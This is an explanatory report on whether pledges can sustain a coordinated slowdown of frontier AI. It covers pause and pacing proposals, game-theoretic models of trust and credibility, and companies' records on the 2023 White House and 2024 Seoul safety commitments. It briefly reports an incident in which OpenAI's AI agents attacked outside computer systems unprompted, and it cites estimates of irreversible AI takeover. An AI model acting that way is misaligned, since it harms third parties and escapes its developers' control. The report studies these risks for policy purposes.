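# Can trust in stated intentions support a coordinated AI slowdown?

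## What would a coordinated slowdown ask each party to promise?

In a coordinated slowdown of artificial intelligence (AI), several AI developers or states would limit how fast they advance AI capabilities, each on condition that the others do too. As of December 2026 it remains a set of proposals, and no treaty or US federal law requires it. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to help develop tools for a coordinated slowdown. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower progress. The employees wrote that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone. A slowdown would therefore depend on promises, and on how far each party believes the others will keep theirs.

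### What frontier AI development consists of

A frontier developer is a company or state programme that builds the most capable AI models. Its main input is computing power, or compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) distinguishes three uses of compute, all of which compete for the same chips. Developers run finished models for customers, which engineers call inference. They do capability research, training stronger models and running experiments to find better methods. They also do safety research, which aims to make models less likely to cause harm.

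A training run is the long computation that turns data into a new model. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier* reports that the most expensive runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. But Epoch AI found that final training runs took only a small share of research spending at each of the three developers it examined. Frontier companies spend heavily on experiments because nobody has yet shown them which ideas work at scale. Limiting only large training runs would therefore leave most of their research compute free.

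AI models also do a growing part of the research. By May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its codebase, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with human researchers still in control of the process. If each model speeds up the work that produces the next, progress can keep accelerating, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

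A strict slowdown would cover most of these activities. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime that forbids training runs above a compute limit, gathers large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, tracks the production of new chips and restricts research that would raise general capabilities. People could still use existing models.

### Pauses, pacing and release gaps

A pause is a complete stop to advancing frontier capabilities for a set time. It is the simplest form of slowdown to state, but proposals differ on what must stop. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would block training runs above a critical compute threshold. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, goes further and says one way to enforce a pause is to make companies spend all their compute on serving customers. A pause can also start after a particular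 event rather than on a set date. Under *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops certain work, the other developers learn of it and stop related work too, and all of them resume only after meeting safety thresholds.

Pacing means slowing capability gains without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei (2026) called for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and wrote that it does not mean halting model training. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calls the term vague. Its own version would shift resources away from automated AI research only after that research crossed a defined danger threshold, so capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

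A third proposal would limit how often companies launch frontier models. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, suggests a minimum interval between a company's releases that grows by a small step after each one until it reaches an agreed ceiling. For example, a developer that launches a frontier model every six weeks might have its interval grow by two weeks each time, up to a ceiling of twelve. After a release on 4 January 2027, its next three could come on 1 March, 10 May and 2 August. At its old pace, it would have made five releases in those 30 weeks. If a rival cheated, the others could shorten their intervals again.

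The table lists what each rule would require of a developer and what an outsider would need to see to know the developer was complying. The example figures in the middle three rows come from the AI Futures Project.

| Rule | What the developer promises | What others must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | To train or improve no frontier model | That no compute goes to such work |
| Compute floors | To give customers at least 70 percent of compute and published safety research 25 percent | How the company classifies its compute, and what it publishes |
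| Lag on research models | To use only models at least nine months old for AI research | Which models its researchers use |
| Risk cap | To keep the risk of catastrophe below 1 percent a month | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |
| Release gap | To wait a minimum number of weeks between frontier releases | Public release dates |

The release gap is by far the easiest promise to check, although the parties would still need a capability or compute threshold to settle which launches count. It is also the weakest, because a company could keep it while its internal models advanced rapidly. Elon Musk, responding to Amodei's call, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Anthropic's own 14-day waiting period applies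 inside the company, where it delays the use of a new model to build better ones, according to The Straits Times's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

### The case for slowing down and the case against

Advocates argue mainly that safety work needs time. Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend) before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. He points to an incident in 2026 in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. The Institute for Progress lists three dangers of fast automated research: new means of cyber or biological attack could arrive before the defences, developers could lose control of their models, and the company with the best internal models could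 gain outsized power. In a worked example, the AI Futures Project puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 percent if development runs at full speed, and at about 40 percent under a risk cap that still keeps the United States ahead of China. Advocates add that the public should have a say, and that deliberation takes time.

Opponents argue that more capable AI could bring faster economic growth and new cures, and that a delay would leave people who might have benefited without them. Their most common objection is that rivals would gain ground. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that if the United States stopped alone it would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) recount in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, collected further objections from people who worry about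 AI themselves. Some told her that worldwide coordination is hopeless, others that regulators understand too little to write good rules, and others that safety research works best just before the dangerous systems arrive, so an early delay achieves little. Urgency is also disputed, since Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent speed-up in capabilities across the industry as of August 2026. Even Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, in part because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

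### Who would promise what to whom

Only a handful of organisations would have to take part. In late 2026 the main American frontier developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. The leading Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose models trail the American ones by some months. The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models, according to a chart by Poleg. However, these developers do not hold most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI judges that most AI compute probably goes to other work, so a promise from the frontier companies would leave much of the hardware uncovered.

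A coordinated slowdown would need promises at three levels. At the lowest, companies in one country would promise each other to follow common safety standards and limit how fast they develop AI. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that each company can slow only itself. A company that stops alone may therefore lose its place at the frontier and leave the world no safer. Competition law is also an obstacle, because authorities are suspicious of rivals who agree to hold back products. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

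Companies and their government would also make promises to each other, and each would have to trust the other to keep them. The companies would promise to obey limits and open their records, and the government would promise to hold every competitor to the same rule. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose pacing today with little preparation. It also warns that a government could abuse a regime based on expert judgements of risk to punish a particular company, whereas a fixed limit on compute applies equally to all companies.

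In an agreement between the United States and China, each government would make promises on behalf of firms it may not control. Washington cannot credibly offer Beijing a restraint that it has no power to impose on OpenAI or Google. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that states matter even though companies build AI, because the American government already buys AI for military use, with awards to four of the companies carrying a ceiling of $200 million, and may grow closer to the industry. The most detailed proposal for an agreement between the two governments is Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project. As *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) summarises it, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029 and pause from 2035 to 2040.

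### Three meanings of trust

Suppose a developer announces that it will not train a model stronger than its current one for a year, provided its rivals do the same. A rival that "trusts" this announcement might believe any of three things.

It might believe that the developer is sincere, meaning that it now intends to do what it has announced. Critics often attack pledges as insincere. When Anthropic's leaders floated a temporary slowdown in mid-2026, the AI researcher Gary Marcus said they wanted people to discuss an option they did not plan to take, according to Outlook Business.

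A party may mean a promise when it makes it and later have good reason to break it, which economists and political scientists call a commitment problem. So even if the developer is sincere, the rival can't be sure it will still want to comply in month nine. Chief executives answer to investors, and governments change. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate that Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them stretching years ahead. Agreements on that scale are a bet on moving fast, and the company has to keep paying for them during a slowdown, whatever its leaders believe about safety.

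Or the rival might believe that it would detect a breach, which has little to do with anyone's character. Unreleased models were behind the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic, so an outsider who followed only the company's public launches would not have seen them at work. A state that doubts everything its adversary says could still accept a deal if it expected to catch cheating early enough to respond. Without a view into the data centres, it might refuse a deal even with an adversary it trusts today, if it expected a new government there next year.

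### Two games

Game theorists describe the choice between racing and holding back with two simple models. Each has two players, A and B. In the tables below, each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters for telling the games apart.

In the prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race:

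| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **A races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing in either case, and B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each.

In the assurance game, which some authors call a trust dilemma or a trust game, each side prefers restraint if the other restrains itself and racing if it does not. These payoffs come from *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which applies the game to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability:

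| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only change is that racing alone is now worth 2 instead of 12. There are now two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and a mutual race, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better once *p* exceeds 1/9, about 11 percent. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 to each side, A would need to be more than 50 percent confident. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 1 + 11*p*, which is always more than 10*p*, so A does better by racing even if it is certain that B will hold back.

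The effect of a promise depends on which game the parties think they are in. In an assurance game, a believable statement of intent can be enough, since it may give each side the confidence it needs to slow down. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would still race even if it believed the other's promise, so something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing.

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, because winning it could still bring war, loss of control over the AI or the end of democratic government at home. Whether the race is an assurance game depends on how a government weighs the dangers. In one of the paper's examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of disaster if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. The United States then builds it if it considers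 a Chinese success equally disastrous. Roussel and colleagues modelled two states that each choose between pausing and a race with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When the states considered losing control of AI only mildly harmful, a race was the only stable outcome, especially when they were nearly level. When they considered it more harmful, the model became an assurance game, and when they considered it more harmful still, both paused whatever the other did. For some values the leader paused while the state behind it raced, so the two sides need not share incentives.

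The outcome depends on what each government believes it stands to lose, which outsiders cannot observe directly. A conditional pledge amounts to a claim about that belief. A party that says "we will stop if you stop" is claiming to prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. Many public statements leave unclear whether the speaker has that preference. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pressed Amodei to say whether he would want or oppose an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties.

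## When does a statement of intent give others reason to believe it?

A rival that hears a conditional pledge has to judge whether the speaker means it, and whether the speaker will still want to keep it once that requires a large sacrifice. Economists and political scientists have studied both problems since the 1950s, mostly in the context of war, and some have recently applied the results to AI.

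### The commitment problem

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when war harms both sides and some settlement should leave both better off. One of his answers is that leaders hide what they know about their own strength and resolve. The other is the commitment problem, which is acute between states because no authority above them can enforce a deal.

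Fearon's simplest example is two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeating the encounter doesn't help, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate later.

His model of a shifting balance of power is closer to the situation in AI. Suppose two states divide something worth 1 a year, and each values next year's share at 90 percent of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of winning the whole stream, and fighting would reduce each state's payoff by 1. Fighting is therefore worth 4 to each, while an even split is worth 5. But from next year, one of the states will have an 80 percent chance of winning. It will then be able to demand nearly everything, since fighting will be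 worth only 1 to its rival. Even if the rising state gives up its whole share this year, the rival can expect only 1 now and 0.9 from all later years. That total of 1.9 is less than the 4 it can expect from fighting now, so it does better to attack at once. Both states would gain if the rising one could promise to keep to the even split, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it was stronger.

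The two states in this model understand each other's motives perfectly. Their distrust comes from the situation, so a more sincere statement would not remove it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, applies Fearon's argument to a race for superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems in particular contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it.

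*Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) recounts how the economist Thomas Schelling encountered a related problem in the 1950s. The United States threatened nuclear war to protect its allies, but carrying out the threat would have invited the country's own destruction, so an enemy could expect it to back down.

*Demonstrating Restraint* considers whether the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other countries, and gives two reasons why the commitment problem is unusually severe for AI. One, which it calls the power shift problem, is that the promise would have to hold after AI had made the United States much stronger, when penalties that look large today might look trivial. Companies face a smaller version of this problem. If two developers are equally advanced, breaking a pause might put one of them a few weeks ahead.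 If automated research compounds, breaking it later could give that developer a lasting lead, so the temptation would grow during the pause.

The paper's other reason is the type shift problem. Models of signalling usually assume that a state's aims stay fixed, but leaders are replaced or change their minds. Leaders may also become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. At a company, a new chief executive or board inherits promises made by others. The pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, from 2035 to 2040, would have to last through the 2036 American presidential election.

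### How much trust restraint requires

The 11 percent threshold in the assurance game from *The Manhattan Trap* follows from that game's particular numbers. In general, the confidence a party needs depends on four payoffs:

- *C*, when both restrain
- *T*, when it races while the other restrains
- *R*, when both race
- *S*, when it restrains while the other races

If A thinks that B will restrain with probability *p*, restraint is worth *pC* + (1 − *p*)*S* to A on average, and racing is worth *pT* + (1 − *p*)*R*. Restraint is at least as good when

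*p*(*C* − *T*) ≥ (1 − *p*)(*R* − *S*).

The left side is what A gains by restraining if B restrains too, multiplied by the chance of that. The right side is what A loses by restraining if B races, multiplied by the chance of that. In an assurance game *C* is greater than *T* and *R* is greater than *S*, and the condition becomes

*p* ≥ (*R* − *S*) / ((*R* − *S*) + (*C* − *T*)).

If *C* = 4, *T* = 3, *R* = 2 and *S* = 0, the threshold is 2/(2 + 1), so A must be at least 67 percent confident that B will restrain itself. If A could spot a breach early enough to recover some of the lost ground, raising *S* to 1, the threshold would fall to 1/(1 + 1), or 50 percent. A could then accept a less reliable partner without learning anything new about B's character.

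In the prisoner's dilemma, where *T* is greater than *C*, no value of *p* is high enough.

Reassurance can even backfire. Suppose A would rather fall behind than be in a two-way race, but would still exploit a rival that stopped: *C* = 4, *T* = 5, *R* = 0 and *S* = 1. A then restrains only if it thinks the chance of B restraining is 50 percent or less, so a convincing promise from B would lead A to race. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses the same inequality to study competing AI companies and notes this exception.

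The threshold also appears in the political scientist Andrew Kydd's account of trust between states. Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it, and argues that a state seeking only security needs a minimum level of that belief before it will cooperate. This belief is about what the other side prefers, while *p* is the probability that it will actually hold back. Suppose A is 80 percent sure that B prefers mutual restraint. A also knows that B has doubts about A, so it thinks that even a willing B would hold back only 75 percent of the time. Then *p* is 60 percent, which is below the 67 percent A needs, and A races even though both sides may have wanted to stop. Kydd's models allow for such tragic outcomes, but he thinks it far more likely that at least one of two states spiraling into hostility has aggressive aims.

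### What talk alone can convey

Economists call a statement cheap talk if there is no penalty for making it or for going back on it. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such statements can be useful but don't reliably lead to good outcomes. They suggest two tests for a stated plan. A statement is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if, once the listener believes it, the speaker has reason to carry it out. If someone tells a friend which restaurant she is going to because she hopes he will join her, her statement passes both tests. In a prisoner's dilemma, "I will hold back" fails both, because the speaker wants its rival to hold back whatever its own plans are, and it gains by racing even if the rival believes it.

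Most speakers share some but not all of their listeners' interests. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that talk can still convey some information then, provided it stays vague. Suppose a developer knows how dangerous the next generation of models will be on a scale from 0 to 100, while its rival considers every value equally likely. The developer wants the rival to believe a figure ten points too high, so that the rival slows down a little more. Exact figures cannot be credible, because the rival would subtract ten, so the developer would add twenty, and so on.

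A choice between two words can be credible, however. If the developer uses "low" for values below 30 and "high" for values above, the rival takes "low" to mean about 15 and "high" to mean about 65. When the true value is 20, the developer would like the rival to believe 30. Since 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is, the developer honestly says "low". A scale with more than two words would not be credible in this example. If the developer wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, the rival would learn nothing from its statements.

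States bargaining over a dispute have a strong incentive to exaggerate. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Russia did go on to fight, but Fearon recounts that the warning had little effect in Berlin because German leaders knew Russia had reason to give it whether or not it was true. The German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering" three days earlier.

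In an assurance game both sides want the same outcome, so promises should be easier to believe. Fearon thought that communication would easily settle such a game, and that two states were unlikely to fail at it if coordination were their only problem. The game theorist Robert Aumann had raised an objection in 1990. With the payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0, a party that has decided to race gets 3 if the other restrains and 2 if the other races too. It therefore gains by saying "I will restrain", just as an honest party does. Since both would make the same promise, the listener cannot tell from it which one is speaking. In Farrell and Rabin's terms, the promise is self-committing but not self-signalling.

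Aumann's objection applies whenever a party does better by racing alone than by racing against others. *The Manhattan Trap* assigns a payoff of 2 to a lone racer and 1 to each side in a mutual race, so the objection applies there. A party that believed any race would end in the same disaster, however many took part, would gain nothing by deceiving the others. Its promise would then be believable, but only to a listener who knew it held this belief.

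Farrell and Rabin accepted that Aumann's objection had force but suspected that talk would still help a good deal. Farrell had argued earlier that the order of events matters. A speaker who makes a promise before deciding what to do, and expects to be believed, does best to keep it. If the speaker has already decided, Aumann's objection is much stronger. Experiments partly support both views. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000), messages led most pairs to cooperate, but *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) found such agreements fragile. By Farrell's reasoning, a company's promise not to train a larger model is more credible if it has not yet ordered the chips than if its data centre is half built.

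### Making a promise expensive to break

Schelling proposed that a government make its threats believable by tying its own hands, so that going back on its word would be impossible or very damaging. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes this from sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands when they set up a penalty that they will suffer only if they fail to follow through, such as punishment by voters. They sink costs when they pay at the start regardless of what happens later, for example by mobilising troops.

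A 2023 policy brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, describes four kinds of costly signal and looks for examples in AI:

| Signal | When the sender pays | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | Large investments in testing facilities |
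| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continuing to account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At once, with a chance to earn some of it back | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

CSET's brief also applied these terms to Anthropic, which had held back its first Claude model until another company released a similar product. The brief treated the delay as an instalment cost that Anthropic accepted to show that it did not want to set off a rush.

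A signal is informative only if an insincere party would be less willing to send it than a sincere one. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 4 to any developer and a mutual race is worth 2, while racing alone is worth 3 to a sincere developer and 6 to an insincere one. To persuade a rival to hold back, the sincere developer would give up as much as 2, the difference between mutual restraint and a mutual race. The insincere one would give up as much as 4, because it means to race while the rival waits. It will therefore match any sunk cost that the sincere developer is willing to bear. *Demonstrating Restraint* reaches the same conclusion about states, for both sunk costs and instalment costs, because an aggressive state has more to gain by calming its adversaries than a peaceful one does.

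Chip accounting may still be worth having for a different reason. It can let others see what a developer is doing, which would be useful even if the accounting cost nothing.

A penalty for breaking the promise works better. If the penalty for racing after a pledge is 3, the insincere developer gets 3 by cheating and 4 by keeping its word, so it keeps its word. But the penalty has to grow with the payoff from racing alone. Once a lead in automated research raises that payoff to 20, a penalty of 3 no longer deters cheating.

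The usual penalty is a damaged reputation, which *Demonstrating Restraint* considers too small on its own. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Other governments punish bad faith by cooperating less afterward, but a dominant state might no longer need their cooperation. A company's investors, like the voters, might not punish a breach that profits them.

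The paper argues that one form of reducible cost is more promising. The United States could place assets in escrow, losing them if it broke its commitment and recovering them if it kept it. The penalty would then not depend on anyone's willingness to punish the United States later. However, governments have little experience with escrow of this kind, and the assets would have to be worth more than the advantage from cheating. A more drastic option is to give up the ability to cheat, for example by building only AI systems that refuse to help attack other countries. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and adversaries would also need to know that no secret system existed.

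These conclusions apply to the hardest case, in which adversaries are certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power. If they doubt that AI can confer such power, or expect to catch up, a weaker signal could reassure them. The paper classifies private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk, but it still describes regular diplomacy as useful because repeated contact gives each side new evidence of whether the other's aims have changed.

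Even where hand-tying would work, governments may not want it. Reiter argues that states avoided it during the Cold War and since, because leaders wanted to be free to stay out of the wrong war. A developer has a similar reason to keep a way out of a pause, in case a rival cheats. An exit clause may be prudent, but it makes leaving easier and so gives others less reason to believe the pledge.

### How signals go wrong

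A company can make a real sacrifice to back up its stated intentions and still fail to convince anyone. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, and said it would not release the model publicly. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the company judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for broad release. It gave selected technology partners access so that defenders could prepare first. On this account, Anthropic gave up sales for safety.

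Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, interprets the same decision as publicity. He points out that Anthropic later added some guardrails and put a new frontier model on general sale. He also recalls that several of Anthropic's founders helped write the 2019 announcement in which OpenAI called its model GPT-2 too dangerous to release. The later sale does not prove him right, since a sincere company might also release a model once it had better safeguards. But if withholding a model attracts enough attention and customers, a company with no interest in restraint would do it too. According to *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a signal's meaning depends on its role in a wider system of information and incentives.

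*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) argues that general-purpose AI models are cheap to convert from civilian to military use, which makes it hard to tell why another state is building them. A state could alarm its neighbours by training a large model for its hospitals. Observers may also misjudge who is sending a signal. Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power, according to research that *Demonstrating Restraint* cites. If Beijing sees American companies this way, it may take one company's breach as a decision by Washington. It may also discount a company's promise when American officials contradict it. CSET notes that a commitment is more credible when public and private leaders send the same message.

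Greater openness would clear up some of these misunderstandings, though it can also help an adversary. Before the war of 1904, Japan knew that its forces were stronger than Russia believed, and it might have won concessions by proving this. But as Fearon explains, Russia had no reason to accept a bare assertion, and a convincing account of how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia counter the plan. Similarly, an AI developer that disclosed its training methods to prove its restraint might show its rivals how to catch up.

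### Whether anyone can know a rival's intentions

The political scientist Sebastian Rosato doubts that great powers can ever be confident that their rivals mean well. Intentions exist in the minds of a few leaders, who have reasons to hide them. The available evidence, such as speeches and military budgets, usually fits both peaceful and aggressive aims. Even a correct reading of a rival's intentions may be out of date within a few years. On this view, an adversary would learn almost nothing from a pledge to slow AI.

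Charles Glaser, Kydd and others replied that states act on probabilities and do not need certainty. An action that an aggressive state would be unlikely to take should shift those probabilities. Kydd's main example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who took a series of steps to withdraw Soviet power from Europe in the late 1980s, many without waiting for the West to respond. An expansionist leader would not have taken these steps, and they eventually persuaded even very suspicious observers.

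How much this disagreement matters depends on how confident a party needs to be. A party that needs to be 50 or 67 percent confident can act on evidence well short of proof. Aumann's own example, with payoffs of 9, 8, 7 and 0, requires 87.5 percent confidence. If the payoff from restraining alone in the earlier example were −20 instead of 0, a party would need about 96 percent. Rosato's doubts therefore matter most for governments that think falling behind in AI would be irreversible. The replies are more persuasive for a government that expects to recover from a rival's breach, since moderate confidence is enough and costly actions can supply it.

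Too much suspicion is also harmful. In *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, Larson (1997) asks whether the United States and the Soviet Union missed chances to regulate their arms race. She counts an opportunity as missed if both sides would have preferred at least one possible agreement to no agreement.

Even perfect knowledge of a rival's present aims would not solve the problem of Fearon's rising state. Gorbachev's withdrawals reassured others partly because they would have been hard to reverse. A developer that only leaves its chips idle offers less reassurance, because it can switch them on again the next day.

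### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI at the time, identified five conditions that make AI companies more likely to cooperate. They were writing about companies investing enough in safety despite competition, but the same reasoning applies to a slowdown. Each condition corresponds to one term in the threshold calculation:

| Condition | What the company believes | Effect |
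|---|---|---|
| High trust | Others will probably cooperate | *p* rises |
| Shared upside | Mutual cooperation would be valuable | *C* rises |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone would cost it little | *S* rises |
| Low advantage | Exploiting others' cooperation would gain it little | *T* falls |
| Shared downside | A mutual race would be bad for it | *R* falls |

Starting from payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, raising *C* or *S* by one point, or lowering *T* or *R* by the same amount, cuts the required confidence from 67 to 50 percent. Companies and governments can therefore improve the odds of a slowdown without making anyone more trustworthy. A fine for cutting corners reduces the gain from cheating. If a company underestimates the dangers, better evidence can show it that a race would do it more harm than it thought. Close competition raises the required confidence, because a small breach might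 be enough to take the lead.

Trust and incentives also affect each other. If every company knows that cheats will pay a heavy fine, each has less reason to cheat and more reason to expect that the others won't. Askell and colleagues describe how trust can build over time, as one company's visible trust encourages another's. Suspicion can build in the same way. Some willingness to forgive helps keep a single mistake or misunderstanding from ending the cooperation.

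To ease competition, OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead. OpenAI gave up little by making this promise while no rival was near that point. It would have to give up the most when the promise took effect, which is when the commitment problem is at its worst.

Askell and colleagues model cooperation as a yes-or-no choice, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Companies can cooperate to different degrees, and others may be unable to tell whether a company has kept an agreement. This is a particular problem for pacing. If a developer promises only to slow its capability gains, its rivals have no clear standard for judging whether it has kept its promise, and they may suspect an honest developer of cheating.

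Cooperation also depends on whether the parties will meet again. Askell and colleagues expect it to be easier over many rounds, because each company can build trust early and retaliate against cheating later. Fearon's gunslingers can do neither. Developers are in a similar position if AI advances so fast that one breach decides the outcome, and Askell and colleagues accept that very rapid progress would make their problem more like a single round. A slowdown could itself restore some of the repeated interaction. For example, under a rule that spaces out frontier releases, each developer could hold back for a few weeks, see whether the others had done the same, and only then commit to a longer wait.

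## Have AI companies kept their earlier safety promises?

If the usual penalty for breaking a pledge is a damaged reputation, others need to know which pledges a company has kept. Researchers have checked whether AI companies kept two large sets of promises, one made to the White House in 2023 and the other at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Both cover safety in general, but only the Seoul set includes a promise to stop developing a model.

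### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. These included promises to have testers attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to publish what their models can and cannot do. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. There was no penalty for breaking the commitments, and the government set up no system to monitor them.

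*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the eight commitments. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. A company earned a point only if it had itself published sufficient evidence by the end of 2024.

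The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 24, Google with 23 and Microsoft with 22. Apple came last with 4. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places and averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies.

Scores also varied widely between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score |
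|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI-made content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The top score is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models automatically received the watermarking points. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84 percent. The two figures for weight security differ because Wang and colleagues list the software company Palantir among the zero scores in one place and give it full marks in another. At least ten of the 16 companies scored zero on weight security.

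All 16 companies had reported their models' capabilities, which also helps sell the models. Only seven had shown that they ran internal red-teaming, and five had reported safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic were credited with sharing non-public information with the government.

A company could score zero and still have kept its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting included a promise to publish evidence, and companies may have good reasons to keep security measures secret. Other scores were generous. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores also don't show whether a company acted because of its promise or would have done the same anyway.

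### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) that May, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish, before the February 2025 summit in France, a safety framework explaining how it would manage severe risks. Each also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below them.

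When the deadline arrived, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that 10 of the original 16 companies had failed to keep part of the promise. It gave six of them an F and none a grade above B-.

More companies published later, and by December 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and the other six had published nothing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight failures among the 20 and notes that none of the three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, had published a framework.

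Some of the published frameworks also left out the promise to stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that nine of the 12 frameworks included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development. A year and a half after Seoul, eight of the 20 signatories had published conditions for halting development of a model.

Even a written condition may be too vague to enforce. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. They calculated that a company matching its best-scoring peer on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median score. They also thought much of the wording was so loose that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. Rivals therefore can't rely on commitments worded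 this way.

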